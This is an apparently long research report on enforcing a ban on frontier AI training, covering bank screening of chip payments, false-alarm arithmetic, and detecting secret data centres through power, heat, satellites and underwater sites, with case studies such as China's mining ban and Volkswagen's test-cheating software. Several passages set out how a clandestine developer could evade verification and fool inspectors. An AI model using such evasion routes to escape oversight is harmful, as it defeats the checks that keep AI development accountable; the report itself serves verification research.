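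The US Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that exporters usually know more than banks about the goods. It asked banks to check certain payments against lists of restricted parties in real time, but to look for other warning signs only after the payment. If a bank can't resolve a serious warning sign, it should refuse the customer's later transactions. A clandestine developer's first payment would therefore usually go through, and one payment might be enough to buy the chips. A bank's later report of the payment could still be useful, because training takes months after the chips arrive.

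The warning signs written specifically for AI chips are addressed to sellers. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven. The first is a customer who received no advanced chips before the export controls began in October 2022, and the second is one who received some before then and many more since. Almost every company that started or expanded during the AI boom fits one of these two signs, so on their own they are nearly useless for finding a secret project.

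Other, more specific signs on the list include an unknown installation address, a home address for more chips than one person would use, and a data centre that can't show it has the power, cooling or space for the servers. BIS recommends that sellers visit the site or use independent auditors. It also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. The 544 chips in Rahman's 34-site network would fall far below that level even if they were all in one building.

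FinCEN's list of key terms, updated in July 2026, has no term for chips, so banks still report suspicious chip purchases under the general export-control term. The agency's alerts that year dealt largely with other threats. Its eighth alert, in October, concerned Iranian abuse of religious charities, according to National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Charity Networks*.

Banks would need new instructions to help enforce a frontier ban, because instructions about illegal exports don't cover chips bought and used inside the United States. If a government made the banned training a crime, banks' existing duty to report suspected crimes would cover payments for it. Banks would also need a description of the account activity to look for. One sign might be heavy spending on servers, electricity and engineers by a company with no customers.

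### What the reports have achieved

FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* is the best public evidence of what banks can see. FinCEN examined 333 reports that used the key term for Russian export controls and were filed between June 2022 and July 2023. Banks and similar institutions filed 96% of them. The reports described almost $1 billion of suspicious activity, or about $3 million per report.

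Banks often noticed changes in who was paying. For example, an American maker of parts for fluid systems received payments from Russia until October 2022, when a company in Central Asia began paying it. A bank could notice that without knowing what the parts were for. In most cases the payment details didn't specify the goods, and the bank worked out the company's industry from other information. Knowing only the industry would be a serious limitation with AI chips, because a dealer may sell both ordinary office servers and the kind used to train AI.

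American banks can also see many payments between foreign companies. Foreign banks often hold accounts at American banks to settle dollar payments, as Global Trade Review's *Banks report US$1bn of suspected Russian export control evasion* explains. A developer in Asia that paid an Asian dealer in dollars might therefore show up in an American bank's records.

According to FinCEN, the reports helped start new investigations, supported existing ones and led to seizures of goods. Axelrod said in FinCEN's accompanying press release that his office had also used them to put companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Neither agency gave numbers or named a case. American law keeps suspicious activity reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 333 were right, or whether a bank reported the wire transfers from China that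 helped fund Hsu's purchases in the Gatekeeper case.

Banks and similar institutions filed only about 700 reports a year on human smuggling from 2023 to 2025, roughly twice their rate for Russian export controls. FinCEN received 67,540 reports on human smuggling in that period, according to Mondaq's *Following The Money*, but money-transfer businesses filed about 97% of them. A small team could read every report if there were a few hundred a year. Banks would probably file far more if a government asked them to report all odd purchases of computer hardware.

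### How well anti-money-laundering works

The best-known criticism of the whole system is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). Pol estimates that the system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs businesses more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

His percentage depends on the total amount of criminal money in the world, which nobody knows. Pape's *AI and cartels push global financial crime to $4.4 trillion* reports one recent estimate of illicit financial activity in 2025, but the figure comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for detecting such activity. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody could evaluate the system properly without better data. Money recovered is also an incomplete measure of success, because it leaves out crimes that the checks deter and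 criminals whom the police catch after the money has gone.

That last point matters for a frontier ban because investigators would be trying to find chips. A bank report that led them to the right building would be a success even if the developer had already spent every dollar. Pol's figure therefore does not imply that banks would miss 99.9% of secret projects, but it is a good reason not to assume that such an expensive system works well.

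Banks and other financial firms filed 137,153 reports about suspected Chinese money-laundering networks between 2020 and 2024, covering about $312 billion, according to Payment Expert's *US watchdog warns on Chinese cartel cash in payments* (2025). Stopping suspicious activity can take much longer than reporting it. In November 2026, FinCEN cut off the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC Global from the American financial system. It said that MEXC had handled at least $16.7 billion linked to sanctions evasion, cybercrime and other illicit activity since May 2021, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). A clandestine developer with 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a correct report left unread for a year would come too late to stop it.

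An international ban would also depend on banks in other countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards against money laundering and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its Recommendation 7 requires countries to apply targeted financial sanctions, such as asset freezes, against people involved in spreading those weapons. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) examines how people evade these sanctions. FIU Latvia's *FATF Report highlights major gaps in global response to Proliferation Financing* (2025) reports that only 16% of the countries assessed had shown high or substantial effectiveness in applying the UN's targeted financial sanctions on proliferation.

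These sanctions are probably the closest existing equivalent to financial rules against forbidden AI projects, but they are easier to apply in one respect, because the UN tells banks whom to look for. Banks searching for a clandestine developer would have no name until somebody else had found the project.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even accurate screening software produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Suppose one payment in 100,000 is for a clandestine project, and a bank's software flags 90% of those payments and 1% of all others. Among 10 million payments, 100 are for clandestine projects, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 innocent payments, so only about one alert in 1,100 is real.

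In general, if p is the share of payments that are for secret projects, s the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of innocent payments that it flags, the proportion of alerts that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

When p is very small, this is close to p × s / f. Raising s from 90% to 100% would therefore hardly improve the proportion, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would improve it almost tenfold. Screening a smaller group of payments in which real cases are ten times as common would help about as much.

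The table shows the effect of looking only at payments to sellers of AI hardware, where one in 1,000 might be for a secret project, and then of adding a second check. The second check, which might compare the payment with chip and electricity records, is assumed to recognise 90% of the real cases that reach it. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Payments screened | Real cases | Real cases caught | Innocent payments flagged | Alerts that are real |
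|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Payments to AI hardware sellers | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 1 in 12 |
| The same, with a second check that clears 90% of false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 81% | 0.1% | 4 in 9 |
| The same, with a second check that clears 99% of false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 81% | 0.01% | 8 in 9 |

The result in the last row is hard to achieve, because the two checks would tend to be wrong about the same companies. For example, a new cloud company that hasn't chosen a building yet would look odd to its bank and be missing from the electricity records.

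The first row is probably too optimistic as well. Ten secret projects making 100 payments each would account for one payment in 100,000 only if there were 100 million payments in all, and the world's banks process far more than that every day. Searching all payments for a secret AI project is therefore hopeless, but it might work to search only the payments to a few hundred companies that sell the hardware.

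A government might accept one real case in 12 alerts, or even in 100, if it thought a secret project could cause a catastrophe. Checking 1,100 alerts at an hour each would take one person about seven months. Keeping that person attentive would be harder, since someone who has just dismissed 1,000 innocent companies may well dismiss the next one even if it is running a secret project.

### What would make the search easier

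The small number of suppliers would help investigators most. They could start from the accounts of Nvidia, the server makers and the larger dealers, and trace payments back to the buyers and their funders. This would be much less useful for second-hand chips.

Large payments also stand out. Each site in Rahman's 34-site network needs about $900,000 of hardware, and a small company with no record of such spending would have trouble explaining even one of those purchases. Its bank could ask who was paying and where the servers would go.

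The bank's information would be more useful alongside other records. For exports, BIS already advises banks to ask for a copy of the licence, and a bank with the application number can track the case online. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, suppliers now also need licences to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, unless all parties have prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). FinCEN had found a network of companies there moving electronics to Russia.

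Inside a country with a ban, a financial intelligence unit could compare payments with the register of chip clusters. A company that had paid for 500 H100s should have a registered data centre and about half a megawatt of electricity. But under the MIRI draft, each purchase for a network of 16-chip sites would be too small to require registration. To find the network, analysts would have to discover that the buyers shared an owner or a source of money.

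### What would make it harder

In August 2026, FinCEN ended the requirement for American companies to report their beneficial owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Analysts therefore lost one of the records they could have used to link the 34 buyers. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Report on Proliferation Financing & Sanctions Evasion* (2025) lists hidden ownership as one of the four main evasion methods FATF identified, along with intermediaries, virtual assets and the misuse of shipping.

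American regulators have also proposed concentrating on "significant or systemic" failures at banks and overlooking minor ones, so a bank that missed one front company might face no penalty. However, the same proposals would require banks to consider FinCEN's priorities when deciding where to focus their efforts. If FinCEN made forbidden AI training a priority, this requirement could help enforce a ban.

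Lawful spending on AI hardware is so large that it could easily hide a secret project. The $31 million for the 34-site network is 0.06% of OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026. An AI company could buy the chips in one ordinary order, and its bank would have no reason to question the purchase.

Trade within one corporate group is even harder to monitor, because the buyer and seller have the same owner and may settle without an ordinary payment. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against the American company Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment to China through its Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). A bank that saw money move between Applied Materials and its subsidiary would have had little reason to question it.

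Buyers can use cryptocurrency to avoid banks for some of their transfers. In September 2026, FinCEN described how online scam operators hire professional launderers, who open shell companies and move money through stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. Two months later, the agency withdrew a proposal that would have made firms identify the parties to smaller cross-border transfers and would have covered cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. But most large server makers want ordinary money, so the buyer would have to find a dealer willing to take cryptocurrency or convert it, which gives an exchange or a bank a chance to notice.

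### Who would be easiest to catch?

Banks would be least likely to detect an established AI or cloud company. Such a company buys chips routinely with legitimate funds, and its bank already knows what it does. If it used chips it already owned, there would be no purchase to detect. The bank might see higher electricity bills, but those would also fit a growing business.

A wealthy individual would have clean money too, so checking its origin would reveal nothing suspicious. The purchases would look stranger, because a new company with one rich backer, no customers and millions of dollars of servers would match several of the warning signs, although an honest start-up might match them as well. The individual could avoid most of these signs by buying an existing data-centre business and ordering chips through it. This would take longer and involve more people, but it would give the bank an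 ordinary explanation for the purchases.

Criminal groups would face an additional risk because they would have to launder their money before spending it. The median amount in the reports on Chinese laundering networks was about $86,000, and the hardware for 34 sites costs 360 times as much. A group that moved the money in amounts of that size would give banks hundreds of chances to notice the laundering. The best launderers might still avoid detection, since their front companies can look ordinary. National Law Review's *FinCEN's IRGC Alert*, which describes how Iran's Revolutionary Guards buy weapons through such companies, calls the customer a bank deals with "otherwise unremarkable-looking". Once a criminal group had a business like that, with a plausible reason to buy servers, its purchases would be about as hard to detect as a wealthy individual's.

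## Could a private data centre stay hidden once it is running?

A developer that has bought its chips without alerting a supplier or a bank still has to run them for weeks or months. This takes a large, steady power supply. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a secret data centre also needs equipment to release that heat outdoors. Investigators can look for the power supply, the cooling equipment and the earlier construction work. What they can see depends mainly on the size of the site.

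### Power, heat and construction

The table is based on estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026. The data centre counts in the last column are rough and probably too low, because many companies run their own data centres without advertising them.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What has similar equipment | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
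|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | very few buildings of the same size | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few small outdoor units | almost any business with air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

Cooling makes a large site conspicuous from above, because a row of cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. Such towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100s, enough to train a model past the MIRI draft's limit in a month, would instead use the same chillers as a mid-sized hotel. About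 3% of American commercial buildings, or around 180,000, have central chillers. A hundred H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container.

Similarly, a utility would notice a new 10-megawatt customer but could not tell from the meter that it was training AI. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when they close. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also have a flat load. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt customer would be one of millions. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft exempts from declaration draw about as much power as two home car chargers.

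Thermal cameras can show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because a data centre's chips and cooling run continuously. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt data centre that was due to have opened. Its cooling units were installed but completely cold, so it was not yet running. SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution satellite image of a Bitcoin mine in Texas that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, and both chose very large sites.

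Construction is easy to see from above. Epoch AI uses free satellite images to work out when builders cleared the land, put on the roof and finished a data centre. But a private group could avoid most of this visible construction by moving into an existing factory or warehouse with a suitable grid connection.

Internet traffic would reveal little about a single site, because the chips exchange nearly all their data inside the building.

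### How well satellites have done

The best public test of satellite detection is a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

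Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The result also doesn't show how well the program detects sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

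The program's success with large sites does not show how many other buildings it would wrongly flag in a real search. If it misjudged one in 1,000 of the about six million commercial buildings in the United States, inspectors would have 6,000 false alarms to check, which would be a lot of work but possible for a government.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, using news reports, permits and company documents to find candidates and satellite images to confirm them. It chose to focus on large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to appear in any news report or database. A site just under 100 megawatts could hold nearly 100,000 H100s.

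None of these figures allow for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a developer tried to hide its site, nobody could rule out a secret facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The developer could put the cooling equipment inside a large factory that already gives off heat, or generate its own power so that no utility had a record of the site.

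An AI company could even more simply hide chips in a data centre that the authorities already know about. A thousand H100s would add only 1% to the power use of a 100-megawatt site, and their heat would not look suspicious in a building that is expected to be hot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore suggests checking that declared data centres have no hidden rooms, which would require inspectors to go inside.

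### Underground and under water

Putting the site underground hides the building but not the heat or the power supply. Sensors near a suspected site can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they are useful for confirming a suspicion rather than searching a country, and that the owner could dampen the vibration.

Water could also hide the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examined whether someone could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Companies have already built small underwater data centres. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. That cylinder drew only 240 kilowatts, whereas the cluster in the study would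 need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 larger capsules.

Teague and colleagues think power and cooling would be manageable, since existing submarine cables carry much more electricity than the data centre would need. Repairs would be the main problem. Large training runs break down every few hours, and engineers often have to unplug, clean or replace a part. Nobody can do that in a sealed capsule without raising it. The developer would have to install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays. Teague and colleagues believe only a well-resourced state could manage a project this large.

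Once such a cluster was running, it would be hard to detect. The temperature rise in the water is roughly

heat output / (heat capacity of water × speed of the current × width of the cluster × depth over which the heat mixes).

Warming one cubic metre of seawater by 1 °C takes about 4 million joules. If a cluster 100 metres wide released 200 megawatts of heat into a current of 0.17 metres a second, and the heat mixed through a depth of 10 metres, the water would warm by 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Most coastal currents are faster, so they would warm less. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts would warm the water by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect.

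The transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating microphone could detect this from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same sound. An underwater site would be easiest to find while its owner was building or repairing it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Most can be tracked by the position signals they broadcast.

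Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site or a disguised industrial building would be a much easier way to evade a ban than a data centre in the sea. A private group would also face coastal authorities, who watch the sea. When the start-up NetworkOcean planned to lower a half-megawatt test capsule into San Francisco Bay for one hour, two California agencies objected that it did not have the permits.

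### What a cooperating government can do

Satellites can photograph any country without its permission, but aerial surveys and checks on electricity use need the host state's help. In a country that enforces the ban, investigators looking for a private group would have that help, along with search powers that foreign inspectors lack.

Investigators might begin by asking utilities for every customer with a large, steady load, then remove the registered data centres and the businesses with an obvious reason to run all night. Suppose that left 10,000 sites of around a megawatt. A hundred inspectors who each visited two sites a day could check them all in 50 working days. If investigators lowered the threshold to 100 kilowatts and a million sites remained, the same inspectors would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. They would then have to rely on chip sales records, tips or payments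 to decide which sites to visit.

The MIRI draft would also let the United States and China demand inspections in any member country, at random or where they suspected a secret network. However, MIRI acknowledges that a developer could use misleading traffic to disguise the links between its sites.

Police already combine such clues to find indoor cannabis farms, which also use a lot of electricity and give off heat. In the Oregon case that became *Kyllo v. United States*, a judge issued a search warrant based on informants' tips, electricity bills and a thermal image of a house. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that American police generally need a warrant before they point a thermal camera at a home. Commercial buildings have less protection, so the ruling would mostly help someone with a few chips in a home garage.

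The same methods have found computers by accident. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands suspected that an industrial unit contained a cannabis farm, because they had heard about visitors at odd hours and seen unusual wiring and ventilation ducts. Their drone detected a lot of heat, and when officers went in they found about 100 Bitcoin-mining machines running on stolen electricity. Machines like these usually draw one to three kilowatts each, so the site probably used about as much power as 100 to 300 H100s. That is smaller than any of the data centres that Clymer's program missed, but the police already had an address to check.

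Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, so a clandestine developer would have little reason to risk detection by stealing it. Many illegal cryptocurrency miners bypass the meter because their business depends on cheap power, and utilities find them by comparing the electricity they send to a neighbourhood with the amount their customers pay for.

### Bitcoin mining in China after the 2021 ban

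China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the largest test so far of whether private owners can keep computers that use a lot of electricity running against a government's orders. Mining machines make huge numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds it earns new bitcoins. In April 2021, about 46% of the world's mining took place in China, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The central government announced a crackdown in May, and provinces began closing the mines.

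Cambridge's estimate for China fell to zero in July and August, rose to 22% in September and was still 21% in January 2022. The researchers doubted that so much mining could have stopped and resumed so quickly. They had estimated miners' locations from the internet addresses that a few mining pools recorded (groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards). Miners who connected through a foreign server appeared to be abroad, and the researchers thought that many Chinese miners had done this until they felt safer.

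Much of the industry did stop at first. The Bitcoin network's total speed, which anyone can estimate from how quickly it produces new blocks of transactions, roughly halved between May and July. But a fifth of the network in early 2022 used around two gigawatts, enough to run two million H100s.

Mining in China continued for years. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, put the country's share at 14%, while the data company CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%. Like Cambridge's figures, these are uncertain because miners can disguise where they are.

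The authorities found sites in several ways. Inner Mongolia opened a telephone hotline for reports of mining. In the eastern province of Jiangsu, officials searched internet traffic for connections to mining pools and announced in late 2021 that they had found about 4,500 addresses where mining used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, or one or two machines, which is much too small for a satellite to see. Around a fifth of the addresses belonged to public bodies, including universities. A miner in Sichuan told CNBC that he had made his operation harder to find by dividing his machines among several sites and connecting them directly to small hydroelectric stations, so that they didn't show up on the main grid.

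The mixed results of China's mining ban are only partly evidence that computers are easy to hide, because some local governments had surplus electricity to sell and little reason to look hard for the people buying it. A government that saw secret AI training as a threat to its survival would probably search much harder than China did for miners.

Mining is also much easier to spread across many sites than training. Each machine guesses independently and sends only a small amount of data to the pool. If police seize one, the others keep running, and if the power fails, the owner loses only the income from those hours. Sites that train a model together have to hold it in memory and keep exchanging updates. Training also needs skilled engineers, whereas an electrician can look after a mine.

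Miners, though, are in some ways harder to hide than AI developers. Their machines can only mine, so anyone who finds one knows what it is for. An H100 has many lawful uses, so an inspector who found 16 of them would still have to prove that they were training a forbidden model. Miners' connections to mining pools are also easier to recognise than encrypted traffic between two offices of the same company.

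### Counting turbines in Memphis

A developer that generated its own electricity would avoid the utility's records, but it would have to hide its generators. xAI's data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, were never secret, since the local chamber of commerce announced the first one in June 2024. When outsiders disagreed with officials about how many gas turbines were running there, they used aerial images to find out.

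xAI installed the turbines because it wanted more power than the grid could quickly supply. It began running them without a permit, under an exemption that lasted 364 days, and then applied for a permit for 15, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site. Memphis's mayor had said that only 15 were in use. The lawyers then released thermal images in which 33 were giving off heat. xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

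The dispute moved to Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi, where xAI installed more turbines to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that the company needed permits under the federal Clean Air Act and was harming the health of people nearby. Its complaint listed at least 27 turbines. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

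xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, denies wrongdoing. It argues that the turbines are mobile because they stand on trailers, and that mobile machines need no permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator agreed, and it has let some of them run for five months beyond the usual 12 because the permanent, permitted turbines are late. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had rejected the "mobile" argument in January, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. xAI also told the court that losing the turbines would force it to shut down suddenly, as IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'* reports. The Justice Department took the company's side and called the data centre vital to national security.

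On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case, and on 30 October she refused xAI's. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continues, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

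The thermal images worked well because the turbines stood in the open at a known address and burned enough gas to power a city. The 27 turbines in the complaint had a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. A clandestine developer with 10,000 H100s could therefore run its whole site on one such turbine, and a group with 1,000 could use a generator the size of those many hospitals keep for emergencies. Hospital generators rarely run for more than a few hours, but one that ran day and night for months would need a gas pipeline or regular fuel deliveries, and the neighbours would hear it.

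## How long do companies hide prohibited activity from regulators?

Investigators who can't find a secret data centre from its power use or heat may still hear about it from someone who works there. But companies have often hidden prohibited activities from their regulators, sometimes for many years.

### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

Known cases don't show how many companies hid prohibited activity and were never caught. Economists partly got around this problem by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big American accounting firms. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, whose enormous accounting fraud came to light in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen that year, and all of them came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of missing another fraud like Enron's. Journalists and short sellers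 (investors who profit when a share price falls) also began looking for further scandals.

The economists compared 353 large former clients of Andersen with 2,404 other large companies. They counted the frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients, then the share of fraud that normally comes to light is

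rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients.

The estimated detection rate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45) for the kinds of misconduct that auditors are best placed to find, so about two-thirds of corporate fraud stays hidden. The true hidden share is probably higher, because some fraud at Andersen's former clients must have escaped even the extra scrutiny.

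The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients scored no worse than other companies on standard measures of accounting manipulation, and between 2004 and 2006, when the attention had faded, the two groups had similar rates of exposed fraud. The sample is small, though, because auditors had exposed only 21 frauds. The economists also counted accounts that companies later had to correct, and some of those errors may not have been deliberate.

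Most of these companies' frauds went unnoticed even though all the companies had auditors. But exposure roughly tripled once many people had a strong reason to look. Under a frontier ban, detection would also depend on how hard governments and others were looking, so the ordinary detection rate of one in three is a poor forecast of how often secret AI projects would be found.

### Who exposes it

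*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined who exposed reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, and the media and auditors 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is responsible for policing such fraud, exposed 6%. In a later version covering 216 cases, employees exposed 17% and short sellers 14.5%, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

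People whose job was to find fraud discovered only 35% of the cases before Congress tightened the accounting rules in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

A private group training a model in secret would have no shares for short sellers to bet against and no published accounts for analysts to question. Employees, regulators and journalists could still expose it, and these three groups exposed about half of the frauds in the 2007 figures. Employees exposed 19% themselves, but they would probably play a larger part than that because journalists often depend on them for information.

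### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that it could not both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and attract enough buyers, so the engineers wrote software to cheat the emissions test.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. Regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, it ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. A later version also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, because it stays still during a test on rollers.

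The company admitted all this in a statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice attached to its guilty plea. Some engineers had objected in the autumn of 2006. A supervisor heard their objections in November, decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The team argued about the project again in October 2007. In 2012, engineers investigating broken exhaust parts explained the software to two senior managers, who told them to destroy the document they had used. Others raised concerns about the steering-wheel check, but a manager approved it in April 2013. All these objections went to superiors inside the company, and none reached a regulator.

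Researchers at West Virginia University were the first outsiders to notice a problem, when they measured emissions while driving on ordinary roads. Their results, published in March 2014, showed that two of the three cars they tested polluted far more on the road than on rollers. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. For more than 18 months, employees responded with false explanations and offers of repairs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the Californian regulator about the software. Volkswagen admitted it in September. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the company's general counsel acknowledged in court that some staff kept deleting files even then.

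The secret had lasted about nine years. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who knew, but a few dozen is a reasonable guess. American prosecutors charged six executives and employees in January 2017 and others in separate cases. In Germany, a court convicted four former managers in May 2025, and cases against the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, and 31 other defendants were still pending, according to Heise's *Emissions fraud*. Some of the accused may not have known, and prosecutors never charged some of the people who did.

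Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $15.7 billion. Its fines and compensation total more than €33 billion, according to Euronews (2025). Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and another former manager to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two convicted managers received suspended sentences, and the verdict was open to appeal.

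The closest parallel under a frontier ban is a declared data centre that runs a forbidden job under a false description. If inspectors always checked the same records in the same way, the operator could write software that showed them a permitted job instead. The alleged Supermicro scheme relied on a similar weakness by giving auditors dummy servers to count. The West Virginia researchers succeeded because they tested the cars under conditions the software wasn't designed to recognise. Inspectors could do something similar by arriving unannounced and measuring power and data traffic themselves.

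The 18 months of false explanations are just as worrying. Regulators already had good evidence of a problem, but the company delayed them for longer than many training runs would last.

### Theranos and DuPont

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013, although its own device could perform only a few of them and gave unreliable results. It ran most of the others on ordinary commercial machines.

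The journalist John Carreyrou describes in *Bad Blood* how Theranos handled a state inspection. Staff showed the inspector the laboratory with the commercial machines. The company's own devices were in another room downstairs, and managers had told employees not to enter or leave it while she was there. Theranos also kept its teams apart, so that few people understood the whole operation, and made staff sign strict confidentiality agreements.

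Theranos had sold tests to the public for about two years before two young employees, and other former staff who talked to Carreyrou, exposed the deception. One, Tyler Shultz, complained to New York's health department under a false name in 2014, but Theranos kept testing patients. The other, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015, and Carreyrou's first article appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* the next month. Federal inspectors found serious faults that autumn, and the regulator revoked the laboratory's licence in 2016. Courts later sentenced Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, to more than 11 years in prison and its president, Ramesh Balwani, to nearly 13.

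DuPont withheld information for much longer. The EPA accused it of failing to report, between 1981 and 2001, what it knew about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. DuPont had evidence that PFOA could pass from pregnant workers to their babies, and it had found the chemical in drinking water near its West Virginia plant. A farmer whose cattle were dying sued, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's internal documents through the court and sent them to the EPA. DuPont settled with the agency for $16.5 million in 2005. In 2017, DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 personal injury claims.

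Three famous cases can't show how long companies hide prohibited activity on average, and they exclude companies that were never caught. But in all three, there was evidence outside the company. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and test it, DuPont's chemical reached a neighbour's land, and Theranos gave patients wrong results. A clandestine developer that kept its model to itself would leave no such evidence, at least until it used the model in a way others could see.

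### How many people can keep a secret

The chance that somebody talks can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same chance p of revealing it in any year. The chance that one person stays quiet for a year is 1 − p. If people decide independently, the probability P of at least one leak within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

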